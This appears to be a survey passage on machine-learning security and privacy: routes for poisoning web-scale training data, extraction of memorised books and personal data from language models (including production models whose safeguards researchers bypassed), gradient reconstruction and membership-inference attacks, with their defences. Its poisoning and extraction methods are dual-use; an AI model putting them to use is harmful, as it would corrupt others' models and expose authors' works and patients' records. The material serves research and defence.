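The team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and checked a sample by hand. Of the 164 code documents in the sample, 66.5% had faults such as broken logic or misused functions. The public filtering pipeline for the code model StarCoder2 nevertheless kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Among the checked documents that passed, 65.2% were faulty, so filtering had hardly changed the proportion. The pipeline checks whether code has the right form, which faulty code can have.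 However, StarCoder2's developers take code from repositories rather than web pages, so the 93.6% applies only if someone first uploads Poison Fountain's output to a repository and it reaches the filter.

The text pipelines filtered Poison Fountain's prose more strictly, but mostly because it looked like technical documentation. The rule responsible removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate, so it was not singling out poison. For one crawler trap, the share of pages that survived the filters of FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, ranged from 0% to 91.9% depending on the page format. Zhang and colleagues also tested poison from three published attacks, which passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the clean versions.

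Common Crawl, a web archive, stored 564 different documents of this output from three sites between January and June 2026. Of these, 495 came from a trap called Nepenthes and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' own developers ran all three sites. Five other sites that people had announced on Reddit contributed nothing, in some cases because they blocked AI crawlers or limited how often visitors could request pages. These results confirm that a crawler will store such pages, but they provide little evidence about how well the tools work for ordinary website owners.

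Zhang and colleagues then searched two of the crawls behind FineWeb, with more than 443 million documents. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in those crawls, and one of them was in FineWeb. The team's copy of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, so about one would be expected.

A page's presence in a corpus doesn't prove that it changed any model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues trained no models on the output, and one incoherent page among hundreds of millions is unlikely to have a measurable effect. Even a much larger amount might not plant anything specific, because the successful backdoor experiments repeated one association hundreds of times, whereas Poison Fountain produces new errors for every request. Its output is more likely to make a model slightly worse overall, and that kind of damage depends on the poison's share of the data.

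### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gave the first convincing evidence that outsiders could get poisoned data into large datasets. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a listed domain's registration lapses, whoever buys the domain can replace its images for everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries.

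They bought some of these domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In tests on their own model, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) made it misclassify a chosen image in 60% of trials. They searched two datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none. One domain did have a new owner, who was only using it to show advertisements.

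Carlini and colleagues' second route used Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep any vandalism present when the software copies an article. The researchers found that they could predict roughly when the software would copy each article. By combining those predictions with records of how fast editors revert changes, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves and did not account for limits on how many edits one person can make.

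Planted data can still reach training by both routes, though less easily than before. After the team's warning, the maintainers of six of the image datasets added cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes. Anyone downloading the images can discard those whose hashes don't match. The team added this as an optional check in the most popular download tool. Three datasets released after the paper's first version came without hashes.

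The check also discards a lot of data. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check rejects the other 1.8 million, though most of them had presumably just been resized or saved in another format.

Carlini and colleagues recommended that Wikipedia copy articles into its snapshots in random order, or hold each snapshot back until trusted editors have had time to correct it. They estimated that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, the foundation decided in January 2026 to publish monthly snapshots from a new system alongside the old ones. The slower schedule gives an attacker fewer chances, but these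 changes don't by themselves make the timing of snapshots unpredictable.

### Checking where data came from

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the dataset's maintainer recorded the hash. Checking hashes stops an attacker who buys an expired domain later, but it doesn't catch poison that was already in the file, such as a comment planted on a page before the crawler first copied it.

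Stopping planted comments requires provenance, a record of where text came from and who could have written it. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive crawls to find newly added comments. Removing all comments would practically close the route they measured, but it would also remove a lot of useful discussion.

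Carlini and colleagues consider accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control more of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for public disclosures. Reddit users had disclosed all three sites whose output Common Crawl stored, so a developer could have excluded them by address. This would not catch attackers who keep their sites secret, so Zhang and colleagues also recommend checking facts and testing what code does.

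### Systems that learn from their users

The best-known real poisoning incidents didn't involve web crawls. Vassilev and colleagues describe three:

- In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. It learned from its conversations, and users corrupted its behaviour so badly that Microsoft took it down within a day.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail service to try to change what its spam filter learned, so that their later malicious messages would get through.
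- On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one family of ransomware, which caused the service to misclassify it.

All three systems continuously learned from their users' data, and the attackers acted after the systems were in use. Such an attacker can submit data, see whether the system's behaviour changes, and try again, without waiting for a crawler or guessing which filters a developer will later apply.

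### Is poisoning "difficult to mount in the real world"?

Vassilev and colleagues made this judgement in March 2025, in the part of their taxonomy about predictive AI. They reasoned that poisoning requires control over the training process. That is reasonable for a hospital classifier trained once on internal records, since an outsider would have to break into the hospital's systems or recruit someone who works there.

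This judgement describes pretraining on web text poorly. The attacker in Graf and colleagues' study has no control over training and only writes on pages that developers later collect. The Nepenthes page shows that machine-generated junk can reach a released dataset without special access. The three incidents also fit the judgement poorly, because anyone who could send an email or talk to Tay could take part.

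Getting enough consistent poison through to change a large model in a chosen way remains difficult. The evidence from Zhang and colleagues extends only as far as the dataset, and Carlini and colleagues found no attack to study. Few people seem to be trying, at least in public. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 Reddit posts about actions against AI, and only 151 involved data poisoning, not counting tools that alter images. However, serious attackers are unlikely to announce their plans on Reddit, so these numbers can't establish that targeted attacks are rare.

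### Contractors, fine-tuning data and federated clients

People who work on a dataset directly can skip most of the steps by which planted data reaches training. A contractor who labels images for a hospital adds labels directly to the training set, so the main uncertainty is whether any contractor is dishonest, or careless enough to let someone else use their account. None of the studies discussed here estimates how likely either is. Having several people label the same item makes a single false label easier to notice, but it costs more and fails if the contractors collude.

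Fine-tuning sets are small enough for people to inspect much more closely than a web crawl, and a hash can show whether a fixed file has changed. However, poisoned examples don't have to be selected from billions of filtered pages, and in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, adding clean examples offered little protection. A developer who downloads example answers from an unknown author is at greater risk than one who commissions them, because if the author poisoned the file before publishing its hash, the hash will still match.

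In federated learning, several parties, such as hospitals, train copies of a model on their own data and send the resulting weight updates to a server, which combines them. A compromised participant can send arbitrary updates without preparing poisoned data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers usually need to control a large share of the participants to ruin the model's general accuracy, but they can plant a targeted error or a backdoor by manipulating the updates of the participants they control. Most such backdoors fade unless those participants regularly take part in training. The server can reject unusual updates, but a determined attacker can craft updates that look normal.

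| Route | Who can write | Main obstacle | Evidence on likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Anyone | Text extraction and filters | About 0.13% per page for comments; hundreds of crawler-trap pages in Common Crawl, and one found in FineWeb |
| Labelling contractors | Recruited workers | Comparison with other workers' labels | No estimate |
| Fine-tuning data | Authors of examples and public datasets | Human review of a small set | Experiments on the effect, but no estimate of entry |
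| User feedback | Any user, if the operator trains on it | Spam controls and delayed updates | Three documented incidents |
| Federated clients | Participating organisations or devices | Rejection of unusual updates | Attacks in research settings |

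## Memorised training data and how it comes out

AI models can leak their training data. A language model sometimes outputs a training passage word for word, and some attacks infer records that the model never outputs.

### Why models memorise

Repetition is the simplest cause of memorisation, since each repeat moves the weights a little further towards predicting the passage. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

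Models also memorise examples that occur only once, if they are unusual. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that an accurate model sometimes has to. He measures how far a model $h$ has memorised the label $y_i$ of example $x_i$ by comparing training on the full dataset $S$ with training on $S$ without that example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid S] - \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid S \text{ without } i]$$

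The score is near 0 for a typical pneumonia X-ray, because the model can learn the same thing from the other X-rays. It is near 1 for an image that the model gets right only because it trained on that image.

Suppose a hospital's archive covers a few common conditions and thousands of rare ones, many of which appear in exactly one image. The training algorithm can't tell whether such an image shows a real rare condition or is a labelling mistake. If it ignores these images, the model will also fail on future patients with the same conditions. Feldman proves a lower bound on the cost:

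$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of lone examples the model gets wrong}$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a condition that appeared once in the training data. With 100,000 images and many rare conditions, $\tau_1$ might be about 1 in 100,000. If 20,000 of the images are each the only example of their condition, a model that gets them all wrong has an error rate at least 20 percentage points higher than necessary. If there are few real rare conditions, $\tau_1$ is much smaller and memorising lone examples helps little.

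The proof assumes that learning about one condition teaches the model nothing about another, which exaggerates the need to memorise. It is also about memorising labels, so it doesn't show that an accurate classifier must store whole images. But it explains why privacy and accuracy conflict most for unusual people. Oualha (2025) notes in *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* that memorising rare classes makes minorities easy targets.

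### How much a model can store

A model also needs room for what it memorises. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this room in bits. They compare the probability that the trained model gives a passage $x$ with the probability from a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}\right)$$

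If the trained model gives the passage a probability 1,000 times as high, it has memorised about 10 bits of it.

One study trained small GPT-style models, with up to 20 million parameters, on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so anything a model stores about them is memorisation. The amount stored grew with the dataset until it reached about 3.6 bits per parameter, and then stopped growing. On real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, after which they relied more on general patterns.

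The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the model and on how researchers measure it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that a similar test on another family of models gave about 0.78. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports an earlier estimate of about 2, based on invented facts.

Even 3.6 bits per parameter is very little compared with the amount of pretraining text. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. But 29 billion bits is also enough for about 13,000 uncompressed books the length of *The Great Gatsby*. A model can therefore store particular books in full even if it stores almost none of its training data overall.

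Fine-tuning on a small dataset leaves much more room to memorise each record. Developers often fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives a lower bound on storage capacity of 2.00 bits per adapter parameter for one 1.5-billion-parameter model. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold 2.5 megabytes, enough for several thousand short radiology reports. The experiments used random sequences and long training runs, so an ordinary fine-tuning run may store much less.

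### Prefix, continuation and repeated sampling

The standard test for extraction uses a passage from the training data, usually 100 tokens long. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and checks whether it outputs the remaining 50 exactly. Most testers use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token and so produces the same output for a given prefix every time.

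Greedy decoding misses some memorised passages. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Pythia 12B, an open model. The output matched the passage for 36 tokens, but the correct next token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the output never returned to the passage. When the model instead chose each token at random from the 40 most probable, weighted by probability, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation.

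Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how likely a passage is to appear at least once in $n$ samples. If one sample reproduces it with probability $p_z$, they call the passage $(n,p)$-discoverably extractable when

$$1-(1-p_z)^n \ge p$$

For the Pythia passage, ten samples give an 83% chance of at least one exact copy, and 17 samples give 95%. If $p_z$ were 0.1%, reaching 95% would take about 3,000 samples. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate $p_z$ without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of the 50 tokens.

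An attacker can make use of more samples from a model if they can recognise the correct one. A thief can check each credit card number elsewhere and discard the failures, but someone trying to recover an unknown paragraph may have no way of telling which of 1,000 versions is real.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

The first well-known extraction study of a large language model was *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues. They had GPT-2 generate hundreds of thousands of passages, used membership tests to choose 1,800 likely candidates, and confirmed that 604 of them came from the training data.

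In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they had recovered more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT for about $200. OpenAI had not published the training data, so they counted an output as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched a large collection of web text. They showed that extraction was possible, but because they searched for any memorised text, they couldn't tell how much of a particular work the model had stored.

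### Books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured this for 200 books and 14 open-weight models. They tested a 100-token passage every ten characters through each book and counted it as extracted if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding, since a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 87% would just miss it.

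Most models had memorised very little of most books. About 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and still covered 43% at a stricter threshold of 50%. They covered only 0.38% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, even at a 1% threshold.

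These measurements require the attacker to already have half of each passage. For *Harry Potter*, Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words and let it continue from its own output. It produced nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case.

Longer prefixes uncovered more of some books. Coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token ones, so a low result in the standard test doesn't prove that a book is absent from the weights. The developer's choices also affect how much a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other developers had memorised about 4% and 6%.

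Morris and colleagues object to treating every extracted passage as memorised, because a model can complete some text from general knowledge. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic can finish a sum it never trained on. They removed all duplicates from a collection of web text, trained models on it, and tried to extract 64-token passages. With enough training text, the extraction rate was almost the same for training passages as for new ones, so general patterns explained all the successes.

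This objection has little force against the results for novels. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on four books published after training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold. In one of the books, no other passage reached even a ten-trillionth of a percent. Morris and colleagues probably got different results because they used short pieces of web pages that occurred once, whereas popular novels contain long stretches of original prose and occur many times.

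### Books in production models

Commercial services add safeguards to their models, such as training them to refuse and filtering their outputs. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such services in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. Two of the models continued the text only after the researchers had bypassed their safeguards.

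The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised. GPT-4.1 stopped producing the text after the first chapter, but yielded more when the researchers started again at each chapter. *Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to extract. Although the researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised well, most runs on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

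In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety training removes memorised text or only stops the model from outputting it. They compared Llama 3.1 405B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Before that training, the model's output matched up to 92% of a book's text. Afterwards, the match fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%. When the team fine-tuned the model on novels by a different author to write prose from plot summaries, this rose again to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

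The fine-tuning data contained none of the tested books, so the model must already have stored their text. In tests of three commercial models on another novel, the models reproduced about as much text after fine-tuning on old public-domain novels, but very little after fine-tuning on machine-written stories. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on text similar to the original corpus makes memorised passages accessible again.

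Liu and colleagues' percentages need more caution than those for the production services because the study combines 100 attempts per excerpt and counts any match of five words or more. Across 153 tests of commercial models fine-tuned on another author, average coverage was 48.5%, but more than three-quarters of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words. Passages of at least 50 words accounted for only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of an average book. *Coraline* was the most extreme exception, with such passages from GPT-4o covering 68.9% of the book.

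### Personal and clinical records

The percentages for famous novels don't apply to personal data, because few private records have thousands of copies online. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads, a review site, and how much of it the models reproduced.

Models sometimes output personal details from their training data. Of the 604 memorised passages extracted from GPT-2, 46 contained the names of individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details. Some of the passages each appeared in only one training document. In the ChatGPT study, 16.9% of the outputs the researchers checked contained memorised personal information. Most of these details were on public web pages, so the two studies are stronger evidence about the leakage of contact details people have posted online than about the leakage of confidential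 files.

A test that requires 50 matching tokens can miss a leaked phone number, which is much shorter. An exact match of a ten-digit number is strong evidence of memorisation, because a random guess would succeed once in ten billion tries. An email address is weaker evidence. If a company gives all its employees addresses of the form firstname.lastname, a model can produce the right one for someone who was never in its training data.

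Evidence on clinical text is sparse. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on hospital notes and tried to recover patients' names together with their conditions. Simple methods recovered nothing meaningful, though the researchers warned that better attacks might succeed. BERT fills in missing words and doesn't write continuous text, so this is only modestly reassuring about the models hospitals might use today.

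Clinical data is also repetitive. The Boston X-ray dataset has almost six images per patient, and doctors often copy text from one note to the next. When a hospital fine-tunes a large model for several passes over a few thousand records, it repeats every record, and the model has ample capacity to store them. However, an attacker seldom has the first half of a patient's note to use as a prefix.

### Reconstruction from weights and updates

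A model's weights depend on every record used in training, so an attacker who knows the other records can sometimes work out a missing one. Suppose a model is just the average blood pressure of 100 patients. An attacker who knows the average and 99 of the values can find the last one by subtraction. Neural networks don't allow this simple calculation, but an attacker can train many reference models, each on the known records plus a different candidate, and learn how the missing record affects the weights. The attacker needs the weights and nearly all of the training data, so this method is mostly useful for testing the worst case.

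Federated learning gives attackers something more revealing than the finished weights. Each hospital's update is often a gradient, which states how each weight should change to reduce the loss on its own patients' records. Consider a layer that computes $Wx+b$ from a patient's record $x$. For a single record, the gradients of the loss $L$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta x^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta$$

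where $\delta$ is the error signal that reaches the layer. Anyone who sees both can divide a row of the first by the matching non-zero entry of the second and get $x$ exactly.

If the update covers many patients, the division gives a mixture of their records. The attacker can then use gradient matching, which Oualha describes. The attacker starts with a random dummy record, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the record until that gradient is close to the real one. This gets harder as hospitals combine more records or take more training steps before sending an update, because many sets of records would then fit the update. Hospitals can also use secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of all their updates.

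Reconstructed images can look more revealing than they are. Attackers often use a model of natural images to fill in details that the gradient doesn't determine. Some of the detail in a sharp reconstructed X-ray may therefore reflect how X-rays generally look rather than the patient.

### Inversion, attribute inference and property inference

*Model inversion* starts with a blank or random input and changes it step by step to raise the model's score for a chosen class. It works best when the attacker has the model's weights, but the scores alone can be enough. How much it reveals depends on what the class covers. In a face recognition system, each class is one person, so the result may resemble someone in the training data. In an X-ray classifier, the class "pneumonia" covers thousands of patients, so the result shows what pneumonia usually looks like.

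In *attribute inference*, an attacker might know a patient's age, sex and treatment and want to find out whether they have diabetes. The attacker queries the model with both possibilities and picks the one that fits the known facts better. If 80% of similar patients have diabetes, the attacker will be right about 80% of the time, even for people whose records the model never trained on. The guess can harm the patient, but leaving their record out of training wouldn't have prevented it. Leakage is only the attacker's extra accuracy for people in the training set compared with similar people outside it.

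*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compares inferring a sensitive value from a model with predicting it from general statistics. Attackers who could only query the model rarely learned anything they couldn't have predicted from the statistics. Attackers with the model's weights could identify some records with the sensitive value that they would have missed using the statistics alone.

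*Property inference* usually relies on reference models. To find out whether more than half of a hospital's training records came from women, the attacker trains some reference models on datasets where this is true and others on datasets where it isn't, then checks which group the hospital's model resembles. A correct answer is evidence of leakage only if the attacker couldn't have guessed it, for instance from public figures on the hospital's patients.

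| Attack | What it recovers | Access | What can look like leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Training text or images | Queries | Text that anyone who knows the pattern could complete |
| Reconstruction from weights | One record | Weights and most other records | Details typical of all such records |
| Reconstruction from gradients | Records behind one update | Individual updates | Details filled in by an image model |
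| Model inversion | A typical member of a class | Scores or weights | An average that matches no one in particular |
| Attribute inference | One unknown value | Queries or weights, plus part of the record | A prediction that works equally well for non-members |
| Property inference | A fact about the whole dataset | Queries or weights | A share known from public statistics |

Authors classify these attacks differently. According to Kiribuchi and colleagues, the US taxonomy groups attribute inference, model inversion and reconstruction under one heading. Oualha treats attribute and property inference as kinds of membership inference. Success rates reported under the same attack name may therefore be for different attacks.

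### Deduplication, output filters and unlearning

Deduplication removes repeated text before training. It is probably the most useful of these defences for web data, because it reduces the main cause of memorisation, but finding every copy is hard. Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the longest passages that their models had reproduced. About 90% of the passages with more than 150 words seemed to be missing, but only about 13% did when the search ignored capital letters and punctuation. Software that removes only exact copies would have kept the copies that differed in these small ways.

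Removing duplicate pages leaves a famous quotation repeated across the different pages that contain it. Cooper and colleagues found such quotations in Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. Developers may also repeat some pages after deduplication, as Olmo 3's developers did with their best ones. Deduplication doesn't protect an unusual record that occurs only once.

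Output filters compare an answer with a list of protected texts and block it if it matches. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty response with the title of the book it had been about to quote, yet Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of *Harry Potter* from it. A filter doesn't change the weights, so it offers no protection once someone has a copy of the model. Limiting the number of queries helps protect passages that the model outputs only once in thousands of samples, but not those it outputs on the first attempt.

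Filters work less well for private data than for books. A hospital would need a searchable list of everything it wants to protect, which is another sensitive database to secure. Filters that look for exact wording also miss paraphrases. This matters more for private data, because a paraphrased diagnosis still reveals the patient's diagnosis, while a retold chapter of a novel is no longer a copy of the text.

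Unlearning tries to remove a record's influence after training. *Exact unlearning* retrains without the record. To reduce the computation, a developer can partition the data and train a separate model on each part, as in the certified defences against poisoning, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model. This removes the record's influence if the developer finds every copy, but partitioning lowers accuracy, as it does in those defences.

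*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the existing weights instead, for example by training the model on wrong answers in place of the sensitive ones. This takes much less computation, but a model that has stopped outputting a record may still store it, as the fine-tuning results for books suggest. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested several approximate methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness. The models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. Storing the weights with less precision, a routine way to make models smaller, raised this to 83%.

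Deleting one person's data can also expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) trained language models with and without certain personal details. They found that leaving out some people's details could cause a model to memorise details of others that it had not reproduced before. A developer who honours a deletion request therefore has to test the new model for everyone still in the data, not only for the person who asked.

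## Membership inference: telling whether a record was used in training

A membership test compares a model's response to a record with the response of a model that never trained on that record. A developer who retrains a model without one patient's record can use the test to check that the record no longer affects the model, and an attacker can use it to infer whether the record was ever in the training set. The comparison is difficult because nobody can observe how the same model would have turned out without the record.

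### The guessing game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the attack as a game:

1. A challenger draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads they pick a record from the training set, and on tails a new record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record with its correct label. They can query the model and draw other records from the population.
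4. The attacker guesses how the coin landed.

An attacker who guesses blindly is right half the time. The challenger draws members and non-members from the same population, so the attacker can't tell them apart by the kind of record they are, and any advantage has to come from the model.

### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on training records, so the attacker chooses a threshold and labels every record with a loss below it a member.

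Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on a classifier they had trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The attacker guessed right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most confident, only 48% were members. A clear photograph of a ship has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. The attack was much better at identifying non-members, since all of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members.

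The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, allows for the difficulty of each record. The attacker trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record in question and half without. Each reference model gives the correct label some probability $p$. The attacker converts it to

$$\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, while these converted scores roughly follow a normal distribution. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it. They then query the target model, convert its answer to a score $\phi_{\text{obs}}$, and calculate how much better the first distribution explains it:

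$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

Suppose a hospital's classifier gives the correct label for an X-ray a probability of 0.97, which is a log-odds score of about 3.5. If the X-ray shows a rare condition, reference models trained with it might average 4 and those trained without it 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier's answer is then about 19 times as likely from a model that trained on the X-ray, which is good evidence of membership. For an ordinary X-ray, the two averages might be 3.6 and 3.4. The ratio is then almost exactly 1, so the same answer is no evidence of membership.

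Training the reference models is most of the work. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most of their datasets. The same set can be used to test every record, because each record is in about half of the random samples. But an attacker who learns of a new record later has to train new models that include it. An *offline* version avoids this by using only models trained without the record and estimating how often such a model would be as confident as the target. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack did with the same number of reference models.

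### Error rates and base rates

Carlini and colleagues' results for the loss threshold and LiRA show how misleading an average can be. In the table, "correct guesses" is the accuracy when half the candidates are members. CIFAR-100 is a harder, 100-class version of CIFAR-10, and WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia text.

| Training data | Attack | Correct guesses | True positives at 0.1% false positives |
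|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Loss threshold | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | LiRA | 82.6% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 | Loss threshold | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| WikiText-103 | LiRA | 65.6% | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the loss-threshold attack is right 78% of the time, but it identifies practically no members when limited to one false alarm per thousand non-members. LiRA's accuracy is less than five percentage points higher, but it identifies more than a quarter of members at the same false-alarm rate.

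An attack's accuracy also doesn't show who is at risk. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker, because it reveals with certainty whether some people's records were used in training.

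AUC has a similar weakness. It is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so the attack that exposes 0.1% of users has an AUC barely above 0.5. AUC averages over all thresholds, including those at which the attacker wrongly flags half the non-members.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if few of the candidates are members. With $\pi$ for the share of candidates who are members, the probability that a flagged record is a member is

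$$P(\text{member} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Take 10,000 candidates, of whom 1%, or 100 people, are members. An attack with 10% true positives at 1% false positives flags 10 members and 99 non-members, so a flag is right about 9% of the time. An attack with 5% true positives at 0.1% false positives flags 5 members and about 10 non-members, and a flag is right about a third of the time. The second attack finds half as many members, but an attacker can rely on its flags much more.

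In the guessing game, half the candidates are members, and a record flagged by the first attack would be a member 91% of the time. For real attackers, the probability of membership before the test varies widely. It is well below 1% for someone testing everyone in a city against one hospital's training set. It may be above 50% for a relative who knows that a patient went to that hospital in the right year with the right complaint, and even a weak test could make that relative nearly certain.

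### Conditions for an audit and for an attack

Researchers usually set the decision threshold after looking at which records really were in the training set. An outsider has no such list.

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured how much this advantage helps the attack, and also trained their models more carefully. Membership attacks work best on overfitted models, which predict their training records much better than new ones, and developers already have other reasons to avoid overfitting. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 10.3% of the training records of an ordinary CIFAR-10 model. Standard measures against overfitting, such as varying the training images, cut this to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on a large public collection of images cut it to 0.5%. The classifier's accuracy on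 new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and then to 97.0%.

The team then set the threshold using only reference models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. But with the first set of measures against overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied greatly between target models. A flag was right about 91% of the time when 10% of the candidates were members, and about 67% of the time when 1% were. Even with the unfair advantage, a threshold this strict found only about one in 400 members.

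The flagged records also changed a good deal when the team repeated the whole process with different random choices, although the ranking of records from most to least vulnerable was more stable. A hospital therefore can't rely on one audit to list the patients at risk and then protect only them.

*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes the difference between auditors and outsiders in a broader comparison of attacks on image classifiers. In *audit mode*, the tester knows the true members and uses them to choose the best threshold. In *attack mode*, the tester has only similar data and the reference models trained on it. On CIFAR-100, LiRA's accuracy was 74.2% in audit mode and 67.5% in attack mode. For a simple attack based on the model's confidence in the correct label, the figures were 81.9%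 and 80.3%. Chen and colleagues recommend a method that predicts a suitable threshold for each record, because its accuracy was 80.5% in both modes. But on a harder dataset, its accuracy fell from 57.3% in audit mode to 51.1% in attack mode, which is close to guessing.

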